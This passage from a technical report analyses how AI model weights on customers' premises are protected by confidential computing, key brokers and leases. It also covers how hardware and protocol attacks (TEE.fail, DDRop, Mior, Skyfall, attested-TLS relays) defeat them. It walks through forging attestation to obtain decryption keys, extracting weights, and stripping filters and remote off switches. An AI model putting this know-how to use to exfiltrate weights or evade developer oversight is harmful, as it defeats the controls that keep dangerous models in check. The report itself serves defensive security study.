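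Google Cloud says the connected version runs Gemini inside confidential virtual machines, and only on one specific Dell server configuration with two Intel processors and eight Nvidia H200 GPUs. The customer buys the server and gives Google its service tags, and a Google technician installs the software on site. According to Google Cloud's *Overview of Gemini on GDC connected API*, Google supplies, deploys and manages the software, while the customer maintains the hardware.

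The server must stay connected to the internet so that Google can keep attesting the virtual machines. If this "heartbeat" stops for more than 30 consecutive minutes, the virtual machines shut down until it returns. This works like a short lease. Google presents the shutdown as a response to failed attestation, but Google also runs the other end of the connection, so it could presumably stop a customer's model if it stopped responding.

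Google Cloud's *Installation requirements* lists several Google services that the customer's firewall must let the server reach, including attestation, model downloads, time servers and a "recitation check service". The document does not describe the last one. If it checks the model's answers, as its name suggests, at least one control on an on-premises Gemini still depends on Google's servers.

Google publishes much less about the weights themselves. Google Cloud's *Gemini on Google Distributed Cloud connected API documentation* says in one line that confidential virtual machines and Intel's remote attestation protect model weights and prompts in use. The architecture and installation documents do not explain how Google encrypts the stored weights, which measurements it accepts or who holds the key. They name Intel's attestation service but no equivalent for the Nvidia GPUs, although SiliconANGLE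 (2025) reported that the product supports confidential computing on both kinds of chip.

SiliconANGLE's report on the August 2025 release presents that feature as protection for the customer's data. It also mentions audit logs and tools for detecting harmful content, both of which Google provides for the customer's benefit. Whether a customer could remove the content tools would depend on whether those tools run inside the confidential virtual machines, as the drug company's example shows.

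A disconnected server cannot keep up a heartbeat, so an air-gapped model needs protection that works locally. Cirrascale, a cloud company, offers Gemini in both connected and air-gapped form. A supplier quoted in *Google’s Gemini can now run on a single air-gapped server* says that if someone violates the confidential computing protection, the machine turns off, the model is gone, and a marker records the violation. The machine must then go back to a supplier. In normal use, the server reconnects briefly over a private channel to receive a new version of Gemini. The article concludes that even physical possession of the machine does not give access to the weights, but it relies on the supplier's description and reports no test by an attacker.

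### Revocation as a remote off switch

A customer who accepts a lease lets someone else stop the model. The developer might use that power in a dispute over price or how the customer uses the model, or because a government orders it to. When the US Commerce Department cut foreign nationals off from Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, the order could also have stopped leased copies in other countries within the length of a lease. An attacker who keeps the broker offline for long enough would also cut off every customer that relies on it.

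Developers still have reasons to want the power. Without it, a customer can ignore the contract from the day the key arrives, and a machine with a known security hole can keep running indefinitely. A lease is also transparent, because the customer can read the conditions before signing and refuse them, or pay for a longer lease.

The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic shows how seriously a customer can take the risk. It began when Anthropic sought assurances that the military would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans, and the government refused any restrictions. On 25 September 2026, a federal appeals court voted two to one to uphold the Pentagon's designation of Anthropic as a supply chain risk. The law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer (2026) reports in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* that the majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's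 ability to influence its models was a security risk.

The government's case has merit whatever Anthropic's intentions. A military that depends on a model during an operation cannot easily check a supplier's promise never to interfere, and Anthropic had openly objected to some uses. But Anthropic denies having an off switch for the models it delivered, and a federal court in California found in August that a parallel designation, under a different law, was unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech. Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case, as The Next Web reported in *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (2026). The appeals court's ruling still stood in mid-November.

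A manifest would address part of the Pentagon's worry and make another part worse. A developer could not quietly substitute an altered model, since the manifest names the exact weights and software and the custodian would have to sign a new manifest first. But this would not protect against behaviour that the developer trained into the weights before delivery, because a hash only identifies a file and doesn't show how the model will act. A lease from a broker that Anthropic controls would also give Anthropic the off switch it says it lacks.

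If the Pentagon ran the broker itself, it would decide on renewals, and Anthropic could not cut it off. But if that broker ran on an ordinary server, the Pentagon's administrators could also read the key and decrypt the weights, which the scheme is meant to prevent. Putting the broker in a TEE with fixed rules would hide the key, but then neither side could change the rules alone.

A third party could run the broker under a contract specifying when it may refuse a renewal, or the two sides could agree on a long lease. With a 90-day lease and weekly renewals, the developer would need at least 83 days to stop a model, which is longer than many military operations. The developer would have to wait just as long to retire a filter that someone had learned to bypass.

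## Memory and firmware attacks on protected processors: TEE.fail, DDRop and Mior

A signed manifest and a careful key broker protect the weights only if the hardware keeps the operator from reading a TEE's memory and never signs a report containing a false measurement. Between October 2025 and November 2026, researchers broke both protections on current server processors from Intel and AMD. Two of the attacks, TEE.fail and DDRop, require opening the machine and fitting a small circuit board. The other two, Mior and Skyfall, require only deep control of the machine's software and, for Mior, an ordinary expansion card.

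The circuit boards, called interposers, fit between a memory module and its slot on the motherboard. A processor keeps most of its data in these modules rather than on the chip, and the data travels back and forth over wires called the memory bus. TDX and SEV-SNP encrypt data before it leaves the processor, so anyone who taps the wires sees only ciphertext (encrypted data). An attacker can use a passive interposer to record the traffic or an active one to interfere with it.

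### TEE.fail and encryption that repeats itself

Intel's server processors encrypt memory with a method called AES-XTS, which mixes the address of each block of data into the calculation:

ciphertext = Enc_k(address, data)

The key k stays inside the processor. Nothing in the formula changes from one write to the next, so if the processor writes the same data to the same address twice, the same ciphertext crosses the bus twice. Such encryption is called deterministic. An observer without the key cannot decrypt a block but can tell when its content repeats. Once the observer works out what one ciphertext stands for, they can read every repetition of it at that address.

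Programs that create digital signatures are especially vulnerable. To sign a message, the program typically fills a small table with intermediate results, then looks up entries using the digits of a secret number. An observer who can match each lookup to a table entry learns those digits. With a 16-entry table, each lookup reveals four bits, so 64 lookups reveal a 256-bit number. In ECDSA, a common signature method, the program uses that number only once, but anyone who learns it can calculate the permanent signing key from the signature.

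Chuang, Seto and colleagues, in *TEE.fail*, used this weakness to extract an Intel attestation key from a single signing operation. They also showed that such attacks do not need a well-funded laboratory. They built their equipment for under $1,000 from second-hand parts, using tweezers and simple soldering irons, whereas earlier work had put the cost at about $170,000. They needed control of the operating system as well as access to the hardware, so the attacker in their threat model is both an operator and a physical attacker.

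Intel chose deterministic encryption, despite this weakness, so that it could protect more memory. Its older SGX technology for PCs avoided the weakness but could encrypt only up to 512 megabytes, whereas the server version covers a terabyte. One way to avoid repeated ciphertext is to keep a counter for every block and mix it into the encryption. If each 64-byte block needed an 8-byte counter, the counters for a terabyte would fill 125 gigabytes, and the processor would have to fetch and check them along with the data.

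AMD's processors have the same weakness, which AMD had already partly addressed with "ciphertext hiding". This feature of its newest server chips stops the hypervisor (the software that runs and manages virtual machines) from reading even the encrypted memory of a protected machine, but it doesn't stop an observer on the memory bus from doing so. With the feature present, Chuang and colleagues still extracted signing keys from a confidential virtual machine running OpenSSL, a widely used cryptography library written to resist timing attacks.

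The flaw is in the circuits that encrypt memory, and Intel has indicated that an update cannot change these circuits on existing processors. According to Intel's security announcement *TEE.fail* (2025), the researchers extended their method to the fourth and fifth generations of Intel's Xeon Scalable server processors and to the newer Xeon 6.

### What the stolen attestation key was good for

Intel's attestation relies on a chain of signatures. An Intel program inside a TEE holds a certification key for the chip. The program uses this key to certify a second key, which another Intel program uses to sign attestation reports. The researchers took the certification key from a machine with the status "UpToDate", which Intel's system gives to a fully patched and trusted machine. They then certified a signing key of their own, which let them sign any report on any computer, without a TEE.

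This also undermined attestation for GPUs, although the researchers did not take a key from one. They presented a genuine Nvidia attestation from a different computer as their own. A verifier normally relies on the CPU's report to establish that the GPU belongs to the same protected system, and the researchers could forge that report. They tested the attack on dstack, Phala's toolkit for running software under TDX. Two applications built on dstack, one of them a front end for a language model, passed Nvidia's attestation while the work ran without TEE protection.

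Having a key broker check both the CPU and the GPU therefore adds less security than it appears to. The weights reach the GPU through a program on the CPU, and if that program is running without protection, the operator can read the key as soon as the broker sends it.

The researchers also showed that an attacker may not need to forge an attestation. Secret, a blockchain network for private contracts, keeps a copy of the same master key in a TEE on each of its validators, the computers that run the network. The researchers extracted a private key from one validator's TEE and used it to get the master key, which exposed private data across the network.

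A developer makes the same mistake if it encrypts a model once and gives every customer the same file and key. A customer who extracts the key can decrypt any copy of the file, including one stolen from someone else's disk. Giving each customer a different key limits this damage, but it does not help once someone has the decrypted weights, which are the same for every customer.

None of these demonstrations involved a commercial model's weights, but weights can leak in similar ways. The website Unmitigated Risk has a timeline of attacks that includes HyperTheft, a 2024 attack that extracted model weights by observing ciphertexts. Attackers still have more reason to steal the key, because it is only a few bytes long and decrypts the whole file.

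### DDRop and memory that is out of date

TEE.fail intercepts data on the memory bus. DDRop, an attack published in September 2026 by a team from KU Leuven, ETH Zurich, Durham University and Google, interferes with the bus instead. It exploits the lack of a freshness guarantee in these servers' encrypted memory. When the processor reads a block, it can confirm that the block decrypts properly, but not that it is the last thing the processor wrote there. *DDRop* (De Meulemeester, Gloor et al., 2026) compares such memory to a locked notebook with no page numbers or dates.

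The interposer makes the memory module discard selected writes without the processor noticing. If an address contains the encrypted value 5 and the processor's write of 9 is discarded, the next read returns 5, correctly encrypted, and the processor uses it. The attacker does not need to know the key or decrypt anything.

The parts cost $159 per device in a batch of ten, excluding research and assembly. The device takes minutes to install and runs at the memory's normal speed. Earlier interposers for DDR5, the current type of server memory, had to slow the bus down, which made them easier to notice. The team has published its designs and code, so the next attacker can skip most of the research. According to The Hacker News' *New DDRop Attack Breaks Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP Confidential Computing* (2026), the researchers say DDRop is the first active interposer attack on DDR5 and the first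 to break the integrity of an up-to-date TDX system.

A dropped write is most dangerous when the attacker has chosen the data it should have replaced. TDX gives every protected virtual machine a table of the physical memory it may use, and only Intel's trusted firmware can write to that table. When the firmware adds a page to the table, it first fills the page with empty entries. The researchers dropped those writes, so the page kept entries they had prepared. This worked every time and let a virtual machine under their control reach any address in the computer's memory.

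In one of two tests, they used this access to switch on debug mode in someone else's virtual machine, which lets the operator read everything in it. They could not write a chosen value there, because the victim machine's data is encrypted under a different key, but random corruption set the right bit half the time. They then copied out the machine's memory in readable form and restored the original data. The machine kept running, and its attestation status did not change.

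In the other test, they started their own virtual machine with software of their choice and overwrote its recorded launch measurement with that of a legitimate program. When the machine requested an attestation report, Intel's firmware produced a valid one containing the false measurement. They did not have to steal a key, because the chip itself signed the report.

The operator's TDX settings determine which of these attacks works. In the default mode, called logical integrity, the processor encrypts memory but stores no cryptographic check value with it. In the optional cryptographic integrity mode, it also stores a 29-bit check value, according to an Intel white paper on memory protection. Data written under the wrong key would pass that check by chance about once in 2^29 (537 million) attempts.

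| What the DDRop team did | Logical integrity (default) | Cryptographic integrity (optional) |
|---|---|---|
| Switched on a victim's debug mode and read its memory | Works | Stopped |
| Gave the attacker's own virtual machine a false launch measurement | Works | Still works |

The stronger mode does not stop the forgery because the attacker's virtual machine has its own key, and the attacker changes only data under that key. The check value also does not indicate when the processor wrote the data, so an old block still passes with its old check value.

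The first row is the most alarming for a company that wants to keep its data from a cloud provider, and the stronger mode is a real improvement for that company. The second row is more worrying for a developer whose weights are at a customer's site, because the customer only has to start a virtual machine that passes for the developer's, not break into an existing one.

De Meulemeester and colleagues report that DDRop can interfere with protected virtual machines on AMD's chips, but they claim to have forged attestation only for TDX. A different attack broke AMD's attestation two months later.

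### Mior and Skyfall

SEV-SNP depends on the Reverse Map Table, which records who owns each page of memory and what they may do with it. A security processor on the AMD chip fills in the table while the server starts up. The main processor then uses the table to keep the hypervisor away from protected memory.

*Mior* (2026), from a team at ETH Zurich, shows that the operator can redirect the security processor's writes from main memory to a device they control, in this case a graphics card. Start-up finished without an error, but part of the real table was still blank, including the entry that protects the table itself. The hypervisor could then change the table's protections.

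*New Mior and Skyfall Attacks Let Rogue Cloud Hosts Steal Secrets* (The Hacker News, 2026) gives the fullest account of the tests. The researchers switched on debugging for a virtual machine that was set to disallow it, then read and changed its memory. This succeeded in all 1,000 attempts. In a separate test, they copied the measurement of a harmless virtual machine into a malicious one, whose attestation reports then described the harmless software. Ciphertext hiding was on in both tests and did not prevent either attack.

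Mior needs control of the hypervisor and the BIOS (the firmware that starts the computer), plus an expansion card such as a graphics card. A customer that runs its own server controls the hypervisor and BIOS by default, and an AI server already has several GPUs. The researchers used a modified BIOS that left certain memory settings unlocked. They argue that this is a fair test because AMD's own threat model treats the BIOS as untrusted. They ran the attack on one EPYC 9135, a chip from AMD's current Zen 5 generation. They consider the two previous generations potentially affected but did not test them.

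Skyfall, published the same week by researchers at ETH Zurich and Google, requires only control of the hypervisor. An AMD processor keeps recently used data in a small, fast on-chip store called a cache, and it saves time by predicting where in the cache a piece of data will be. It bases the prediction on a short hash of the address, and different addresses can have the same hash. According to *SKYFALL*, these collisions let privileged software recover data it has no permission to read. The researchers found that a virtual machine that fails to start can leave part of its saved state in the cache, and a hypervisor can cause such a failure on purpose.

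The researchers recovered the contents of a virtual machine's registers (the tiny stores that hold the numbers a processor is working on) and a disk encryption key from test machines. The disk key is a close analogy for a key to encrypted weights, which would also pass through registers. But the researchers had changed the test machine's operating system to pause while the key was in the registers. They say that in a real attack, the hypervisor could step through the program until the key appears. The Hacker News describes no forged attestation with Skyfall, which attacks secrets already inside an approved machine.

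AMD treats fixing both flaws as its responsibility. It lists new SEV firmware for Mior and new microcode (updatable low-level code) for Skyfall, both dated 12 August. It planned to give server makers further firmware in November for Skyfall and in December for Mior, with fixes for embedded chips to follow. Customers then get the BIOS update from their server's manufacturer.

These patches are unlikely to be the last. Mior follows three other attacks on SEV-SNP in little more than a year, each through a different opening:

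- *RMPocalypse*, published in October 2025, corrupted the same table during start-up.
- Fabricked, disclosed in April 2026, misused the chip's memory routing. Tom's Hardware's *Researchers attack AMD's Infinity Fabric to bypass hardware security protections with 'Fabricked'* reports that it gave a malicious host full access to protected memory and could forge attestation reports.
- *Staleus* (2026) made the security processor and the main processor see different contents in the same memory.

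Mior also involves memory routing, but its discoverers say it is a separate flaw that the fix for Fabricked does not address.

Intel's TDX has also had software flaws. Intel has released firmware to address one in the TDX module, CVE-2026-20885, which could expose information or give an attacker more privileges. Intel rates its severity 7.0 out of 10 and considers an attack highly complex.

### One forged report, followed through a key release

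These attacks undermine the protection of weights in the previous section's drug company example. There, the broker did not release the key to the company's unfiltered image, e09b, because the administrator could not make the hardware report the approved measurement, 7c41. Mior lets the administrator do this on an AMD server, and DDRop does the same on an Intel one.

Suppose the administrator adds a function that saves the decrypted weights to an ordinary disk. The theft then goes like this.

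1. The administrator starts the altered image and replaces its recorded measurement, e09b, with 7c41.
2. The program in the image requests the key in the usual way, and the hardware signs a report containing 7c41.
3. The report passes every check, because 7c41 is on the manifest's list and the rest of the evidence is genuine. The broker releases the weights' key, K.
4. The program decrypts the file that has been on the company's disks since delivery and writes the readable weights, W, to a portable drive.

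The broker has done everything right, and its log shows an ordinary release to an approved machine. The developer has no reason to investigate.

The developer's technical responses all act on the key or the machine, and the thief no longer needs either. The broker can refuse to renew the lease, but only the approved software enforces the lease, and the copy on the portable drive runs in other software. The developer can revoke K and encrypt the model again under a new key, but the new file contains the same W that the thief already has. The developer can also sue if it finds out about the theft, but none of these steps restores the filter or the off switch to the stolen copy.

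An administrator using DDRop or Mior could also run the approved image unmodified, let it obtain the key properly, and then read the weights from its memory in debug mode, so that even the measurement would be true. On Intel's chips, the cryptographic integrity mode prevents this attack with DDRop, but not the attack that uses a false measurement.

A patch helps only with later releases and can't recover a model that someone has already extracted. Once AMD has fixed a flaw, the developer can tell the broker to reject reports from older firmware, since AMD's reports include version numbers. The developer has to insist on this because the customer installs the updates, and a customer who wants to extract the weights would rather stay on the vulnerable version. A new model released under a new key is then safe from that flaw.

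TEE.fail also lets an attacker extract a chip's certification key and use it to forge reports on other computers. If Intel learns which key was stolen, it can revoke that key, and a broker that checks for revocation will reject it. But the key works until somebody notices the theft, and the attacker needs only one successful request.

This makes theft of weights different from many other breaches of confidential computing. A bank whose key leaks can change the key, and its old records slowly lose their value. A model's commercial value also declines as better ones appear, but if it could help someone make a toxin on the day of the theft, it can do so years later. The risk also grows with the number of sites. If each of N sites has a probability p of losing the weights in a given year, and the sites are independent, the chance that at least one does is

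1 − (1 − p)^N

With a 1% risk at each of 100 sites, the chance of at least one failure is 63%. The 1% is invented, and real sites are not independent, since they often use the same chips. But a developer that judges the risk one customer at a time will badly underestimate the overall risk.

### Physical attacks and the customer's own machine

Intel and AMD consider physical attacks such as TEE.fail out of scope for their products. Intel says the research does not change its earlier statement to that effect, and AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) says the company plans no mitigations for this reason. Software attacks by a hostile operator are in scope. AMD is patching Mior and Skyfall, and a Google security review of TDX lists the hypervisor, the operating system and the BIOS among the things TDX should protect against.

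The security expert Schneier (2025) rejects the distinction in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves*. He grants that the attacks need physical access, but writes, "that's exactly the threat model secure enclaves are supposed to secure against". Customers buy confidential computing so that they do not have to trust the computer's operator, who usually has physical access to it.

The vendors' position has some merit. Rob Stubbs, commenting on Schneier's post, argues that a processor can hardly protect a whole system against every physical threat, and that doing so requires anti-tamper mechanisms like those in hardware security modules, the sealed devices in which banks and others keep their most important keys. He still values TEEs for protecting data from malicious software on the same machine. Processor makers also do not control who has physical access to the servers, and Intel and AMD had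 stated the limit in public documents before TEE.fail.

Chuang and colleagues place the problem between the two positions. The vendors designed server TEEs for data centres and left physical security to the operator, but many applications use TEEs precisely to avoid trusting the operator. How much that matters for model weights depends on where the machine is and who owns it:

| Attack | What it needs | Server on the customer's premises | Customer renting a confidential virtual machine from a cloud company |
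|---|---|---|---|
| TEE.fail, DDRop | Control of the software and a chance to open the machine | The customer has both | The cloud company has both, the customer neither |
| Mior | Control of the hypervisor and BIOS, and an expansion card | The customer has all three | The cloud company has all three |
| Skyfall | Control of the hypervisor | The customer has it | The cloud company has it |

The vendors' position is reasonable in the cloud. The developer has to trust the cloud company to guard its building, but a large provider has a reputation to lose and little use for one customer's model. Some risk remains, and De Meulemeester and colleagues mention rogue technicians, tampering during delivery, and governments or police that compel access to the hardware. Compelled access could affect a developer whose model runs in a country whose government wants a copy.

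On the customer's premises, the same position leaves the developer relying on the customer for physical security, even though the encryption is meant to keep the customer out. The drug company can open its own server and place a $159 circuit board next to a memory module without anyone outside seeing it. The makers of TDX and SEV-SNP do not claim to protect against a customer willing to do that. OPAQUE wrote the Weight Custody Manifest for deployments on customers' premises. Customers also run the connected version of Gemini on their premises, although Google may use protections that it has not described publicly.

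By the vendors' own account, then, a server that relies on TDX or SEV-SNP alone does not meet RAND's requirement for physical protection at Security Level 4, no matter how well the developer runs its key broker.

Encrypting the weights on such a server still stops a thief who has only the file, and an employee who could copy a folder but would not take a server apart. These attacks also have to be deliberate, so a customer that mounts one would find it hard to plead an accident in court. That may be enough for many commercial models. A drug company, for example, has little to gain from stealing a model it already has permission to use. But encryption is poor protection for a model with dangerous abilities if the customer might want to use it without its filter.

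A developer in that position needs protection that the processor does not supply. It can put the server in a case that erases the keys when someone opens it, much as a supplier describes for the air-gapped version of Gemini. It can also refuse to install the model outside a data centre guarded by a third party, and have the broker check that the machine is there. Neither measure would stop Mior or Skyfall on an unpatched server, because an operator can run those attacks without touching the case.

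## Remote attestation and the question of which machine is answering

To keep a model inside a guarded data centre, the key broker must confirm that a request for the key comes from a machine in that building. An ordinary attestation check can't establish this, because it shows only that some genuine processor is running approved software. A server in the guarded building and another in the customer's basement can both send valid reports with the same measurement. The report may not even show which machine is at the other end of the connection, and in 2026 researchers found this gap in several products.

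### Binding a report to a key or to a connection

TLS, the protocol that secures web connections, begins with a handshake in which a client and a server agree on secret keys over a network that others can read. In TLS 1.3, the client sends g^x and the server sends g^y, and each keeps its exponent secret. Both can then calculate g^xy, but an eavesdropper cannot. The two sides use g^xy and a hash of the messages so far to derive keys for the rest of the handshake and, at its end, new keys for the data itself.

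At this point the client shares a secret with someone but does not know who. The server therefore sends a certificate containing a public key and signs the handshake with the matching private key.

Attested TLS adds an attestation report to this exchange. The report has a free field, which the program in the TEE fills in before the hardware signs. Many designs fill it with a hash of the server's temporary public key, pk, and a nonce, n, which is a fresh random challenge from the client, as in the Weight Custody Manifest:

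field = Hash(pk, n)

Here pk ties the report to whoever holds the private key, but nothing ties it to the connection, so the design is safe only while the private key stays inside the TEE. An attacker who has obtained that key and sits on the network between a key broker, acting as the client, and a genuine TEE can carry out a relay attack.

1. The broker opens a connection and sends its nonce, which the attacker forwards to the TEE.
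2. The TEE returns a genuine report containing pk and the nonce, and the attacker passes it on.
3. The attacker carries out the g^x and g^y exchange with the broker itself, and signs the handshake with the stolen private key.
4. The broker's checks all succeed, and it sends the key to the weights to the attacker's machine.

The attacker has not forged anything. If the field contains only the nonce, the attacker does not need the private key either, because the report is not tied to a particular key.

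A safer design includes a value that depends on the connection's own secrets. TLS has a function for this, the exporter, which both ends can compute:

field = Hash(pk, Exporter(n))

The attacker has separate connections to the broker and the TEE, with different secrets, so the exporter values differ. The broker therefore rejects the TEE's report even if the attacker has the private key. But the keys that protect the data do not exist until the handshake is over, so a report bound to them can only be produced after the handshake.

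### What the automated analysis found

*Intra-handshake.fail (CVE-2026-33697)* (Sardar, Dubeyko and Jacquet, 2026) tests designs that send the attestation report during the handshake. It uses ProVerif, a program that searches a mathematical description of a protocol for any sequence of steps that violates a stated goal. ProVerif assumes an attacker who can read, block and alter every message on the network. The goal tested was that if a client accepts a report the server produced, the connection on which the client accepts it has the same secret as the connection on which the server produced it.

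They checked this for three secrets: g^xy, the client's handshake key and the client's application data key. A design that meets the goal for the application data key also meets it for the other two. That key matters most because it encrypts whatever the client wants to protect, such as a decryption key.

| Contents of the free field | Users named by the researchers |
|---|---|
| Client's TLS nonce | Meta's AI system, in its original design |
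| Separate attestation nonce | None |
| Early exporter, computed before the two sides share a secret | None |
| Server's public key | None |
| Attestation nonce and early exporter | None |
| Attestation nonce and public key | Edgeless Systems' Contrast, Cocos AI, a Confidential Computing Consortium prototype, Meta's updated specification |
| Attestation nonce, public key and early exporter | A draft internet standard |

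All seven designs were open to relay attacks. Sardar (2026), in *Relay Attacks in Intra-handshake Attestation for Confidential Agentic AI Systems*, reported that none achieved the goal even for g^xy, the Diffie-Hellman shared secret, and that every design using the server's public key relies on the private key not leaking. The security company Trail of Bits had reviewed Meta's system without using formal methods and had not found the relay attack. The researchers' own fix, which changes the message in which the server signs the handshake, protects the handshake key but not the application key. They doubt that any report sent during the handshake can protect both.

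The model covers only connections in which the server proves its identity and the two sides exchange g^x and g^y.

An earlier analysis had found a different problem, which Sardar calls a diversion attack in *Identity Crisis in Confidential Computing*. The client connects to a machine that is running the approved software but is not the intended one, and may be in another data centre. The attack affected the draft standard in the table and Intel's RA-TLS, which prepares the report before the handshake. A developer that has insisted on a guarded building loses that protection if the client is diverted to a machine outside it.

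### CVE-2026-33697 and its precondition

The relay attack is listed in the public catalogue of security flaws. NIST's *CVE-2026-33697 Detail* covers Cocos AI, a confidential computing system for AI, from version 0.4.0 to 0.8.2, on both AMD and Intel processors. The attacker must first extract the temporary private key through physical access, a side channel or a flaw in how the processor executes instructions. OSV's *CVE-2026-33697* (2026) rates the severity 7.5 out of 10 and classes the attack as local and highly complex.

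The company behind Cocos AI accepted the finding. In *TLS and TEEs*, Miladinovic, Djukic and Oina concede that the protocol's security depended entirely on one key staying inside the TEE, but note that the key is hard to extract from properly configured current hardware. Oina and Miladinovic explain in *Beyond the Identity Crisis* that version 0.9.0 sends the attestation report after the handshake and includes an exporter value.

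*Intra-handshake (aka Early) Attestation Considered Harmful* (Sardar, Dubeyko and colleagues, 2026) reports that the consortium then archived its prototype in July, and that Privasys, another affected company, switched in September to attestation after the handshake. According to its analysis, Contrast and Meta's system were still vulnerable that month. It also reports that Cocos AI published two further advisories in August, each rated 9.1. One concerned a verifier that could accept an AMD report with an empty free field, which does not bind the report to anything.

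Sardar and colleagues compare the score of 7.5 with lower scores for attacks on the chips, such as 5.9 for Fabricked, and with TEE.fail, which has no entry. They conclude that attested TLS is among the weakest links in confidential computing. The scores are poor evidence for that conclusion because Intel and AMD treat physical attacks as out of scope, which keeps the scores for those attacks low. An attacker may also need a physical attack to get the private key that the Cocos AI relay requires.

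For model weights, the operator's ability to extract secrets from the TEE, which the relay requires, matters more than the relay itself. The Anthropic and Pattern Labs design and the Weight Custody Manifest both use a temporary key pair to deliver the key that decrypts the weights. An operator who has extracted the temporary private key can decrypt the broker's answer without relaying anything, and one who can read the TEE's memory can take the weights directly.

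Connection binding helps more when the temporary key leaks in some other way. The program might receive the key from outside the TEE or generate it from poor random numbers. Some AMD Zen 5 processors had a flaw, CVE-2025-62626, that let a random-number instruction report success even when its output was not random enough. Sardar and colleagues do not claim that this flaw exposed any attested TLS product, but a flaw of this kind could let someone guess a key without breaking into a TEE. A relay also threatens customers, who may send confidential prompts to an impostor.

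### The unfinished standard

The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which sets the internet's technical standards, has a working group called SEAT for joining attestation to TLS. Its charter (IETF, *Secure Evidence and Attestation Transport (seat)*) requires the standard to bind attestation to a TLS 1.3 connection without changing TLS's existing messages. This seems to exclude the researchers' repair, which changes one of those messages. The charter also calls for formal analysis alongside the drafting, which Sardar (2026) says is a first for an IETF group.

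In autumn 2026 the group was still far from a standard. According to the IETF's list of drafts, it had adopted only a description of use cases, dated 15 September. Two rival proposals, one for attestation during the handshake and one for attestation after it, were revised that month but were still individual drafts. An IETF area director had said at a November 2025 meeting that nothing was excluded yet, according to the minutes in IETF's *SEAT*. Sardar co-wrote the proposal for attestation after the handshake and so has a stake in the choice, but others can check the attacks using the published ProVerif models.

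### The vendors' reply

Confidential computing companies answered that the researchers had broken a type of protocol, not attestation itself. In *The Attested TLS Flaw Is Real*, written for Anjuna, which sells a competing approach, Van Lare (2026) notes that the hardware's signatures remain genuine. Van Lare attributes the flaw to timing, because the evidence is sent before the key it should be bound to has been created. Anjuna instead attests each TEE first, gives a shared secret only to those that pass, and builds the connection from that secret.

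Van Lare is right that the relay exploits a weakness in the protocol. Unlike DDRop and Mior, it does not make a chip sign a false report, and a better protocol can stop it. But the alternative must first deliver the shared secret safely to the TEE, which raises the same binding problem. Van Lare also argues that an impostor running identical software would never receive the secret because it could not attest. This is true if the impostor has no TEE, but one with a genuine processor and the approved software can attest unless the verifier also checks which processor it is.

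Moving attestation to after the handshake is not enough by itself either. Kolga and Albers (*Why Your RA-TLS Private Key Is the Weakest Link*, 2026) describe a system from Google Cloud and Fr0ntierX that attests after the handshake but binds the report to the server's public key. They acknowledge that a thief with the private key and a saved report could still impersonate the server. Their remedy is to keep the key in a more privileged part of the confidential virtual machine, which signs on request but never releases it. This stops a bug in the server program from exposing the key, although an attacker who controls the program can still request signatures. It would probably not stop an attack like Mior, which lets the host read a protected machine's memory.

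### Lists of approved processors

A broker can require a particular processor as well as particular software. AMD's attestation reports can include a chip ID, and a Cocos AI policy can already check it. The broker adds one condition to those it applies before releasing a key:

chip ID ∈ approved list

Accepting only listed chips stops diversion to an unlisted machine. It also makes a stolen attestation key less useful, because a key extracted from a second-hand server identifies that server, which is not on the list. An attacker has to reach one of the listed chips instead. Chuang and colleagues, who carried out the TEE.fail attack, mention such lists as a more restrictive alternative to checking location, and report that several blockchain projects are implementing both.

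This approach depends on who compiles the list. Reviewers in the IETF discussions asked how a verifier should obtain legitimate chip IDs, and Sardar and colleagues include this among the main open questions. In a commercial cloud, the provider knows which chips are in its buildings, but the developer must trust it to report them accurately and to update the list whenever it replaces or moves a server.

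For a model on the customer's own premises, the developer could record the chip IDs at installation. This list would stop the customer from starting the model on a second server and a thief from using the encrypted file with a different TEE. But the customer could still open the approved server and fit a DDRop circuit board to it. The false attestation report would then carry the right chip ID, and the broker would release the key.

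### Proof of a known data centre

A developer can accept any machine that a trusted party confirms is in a secure data centre, instead of approving chips one by one. According to Chuang and colleagues, operators of TEE systems began moving to such checks after learning of TEE.fail. One initiative is Proof of Cloud. For example, a cloud company or an inspector could sign a statement linking a chip to a building, and the broker would check it together with the attestation.

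A signed statement of a chip's location is useful only if the signer is honest, the chip has not been moved since, and the building's guards do their job. A large cloud company can plausibly meet those conditions. In a drug company's own server room, however, the guards would work for the party that the developer wants to keep out. A locked cage controlled by a third party would help, but the security would then come from the cage rather than from the signed statement.

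### Distance from signal delay

Signal delay can test a location claim without relying on the operator's word. If a landmark at a known place gets a reply after a round-trip time ρ, the signal has had time to cover only a limited distance, so the machine must lie within a radius of

r = ½ × ρ × ⅔c

where c is the speed of light and ⅔c is roughly its speed in optical fibre. Each millisecond adds 100 kilometres to the radius. Circles around several landmarks narrow the area further.

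In *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation*, Alpay and Alpay (2026) used network round-trip times to check the locations of rented GPUs. For an Nvidia B200, they received replies from 169 internet measurement probes and discarded one whose timing was physically impossible for its registered location. The other 168 placed the machine within 44 kilometres of its claimed data centre. The nearest probe had a round trip of 0.79 milliseconds, which means the machine was within 79 kilometres of that probe. All 11 false locations failed the test. Results were much less precise where the reference points were farther away. For a machine supposedly in Sofia, one set of measurements could not rule out Reykjavik.

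An operator can add delay but can't make a signal travel faster. A short round trip therefore shows that something is nearby, but a long one proves little. This test suits a key broker, which can withhold the key unless a nearby landmark gets a fast reply, so an operator who blocks the test only keeps the model from starting.

The fast reply may not come from the right machine, because an operator could put a small computer in the approved city to answer the timing test and keep the GPU elsewhere. Alpay and Alpay try to prevent this by fingerprinting the GPU, using tiny differences in how quickly its parts reach its memory. They distinguished two Blackwell GPUs with 100% accuracy, but these were different products. To tell apart chips of the same model, they rely on earlier work.

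The fingerprint also does not appear to be part of the timed reply. Alpay and Alpay located the B200 with a network test of an open port, and one full scan of that GPU took about 2.5 seconds, far too long for a method that infers distance from delays of milliseconds. A nearby computer could presumably answer the port test while a distant GPU supplied the fingerprint. To close this gap, the protected chip itself would have to answer a fresh challenge within the time limit, using a key that nobody had stolen. Alpay and Alpay present their method as a check on cooperative hosts and say it is not tamper-proof.

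Even a perfect distance test would offer little protection if the server were on the customer's premises, because the server would be where the contract says and the customer could still physically tamper with it. A test that locates a server only to within a radius of 44 kilometres can distinguish one country from another, but not a guarded data centre from an office across the street.

### Chip location in US law

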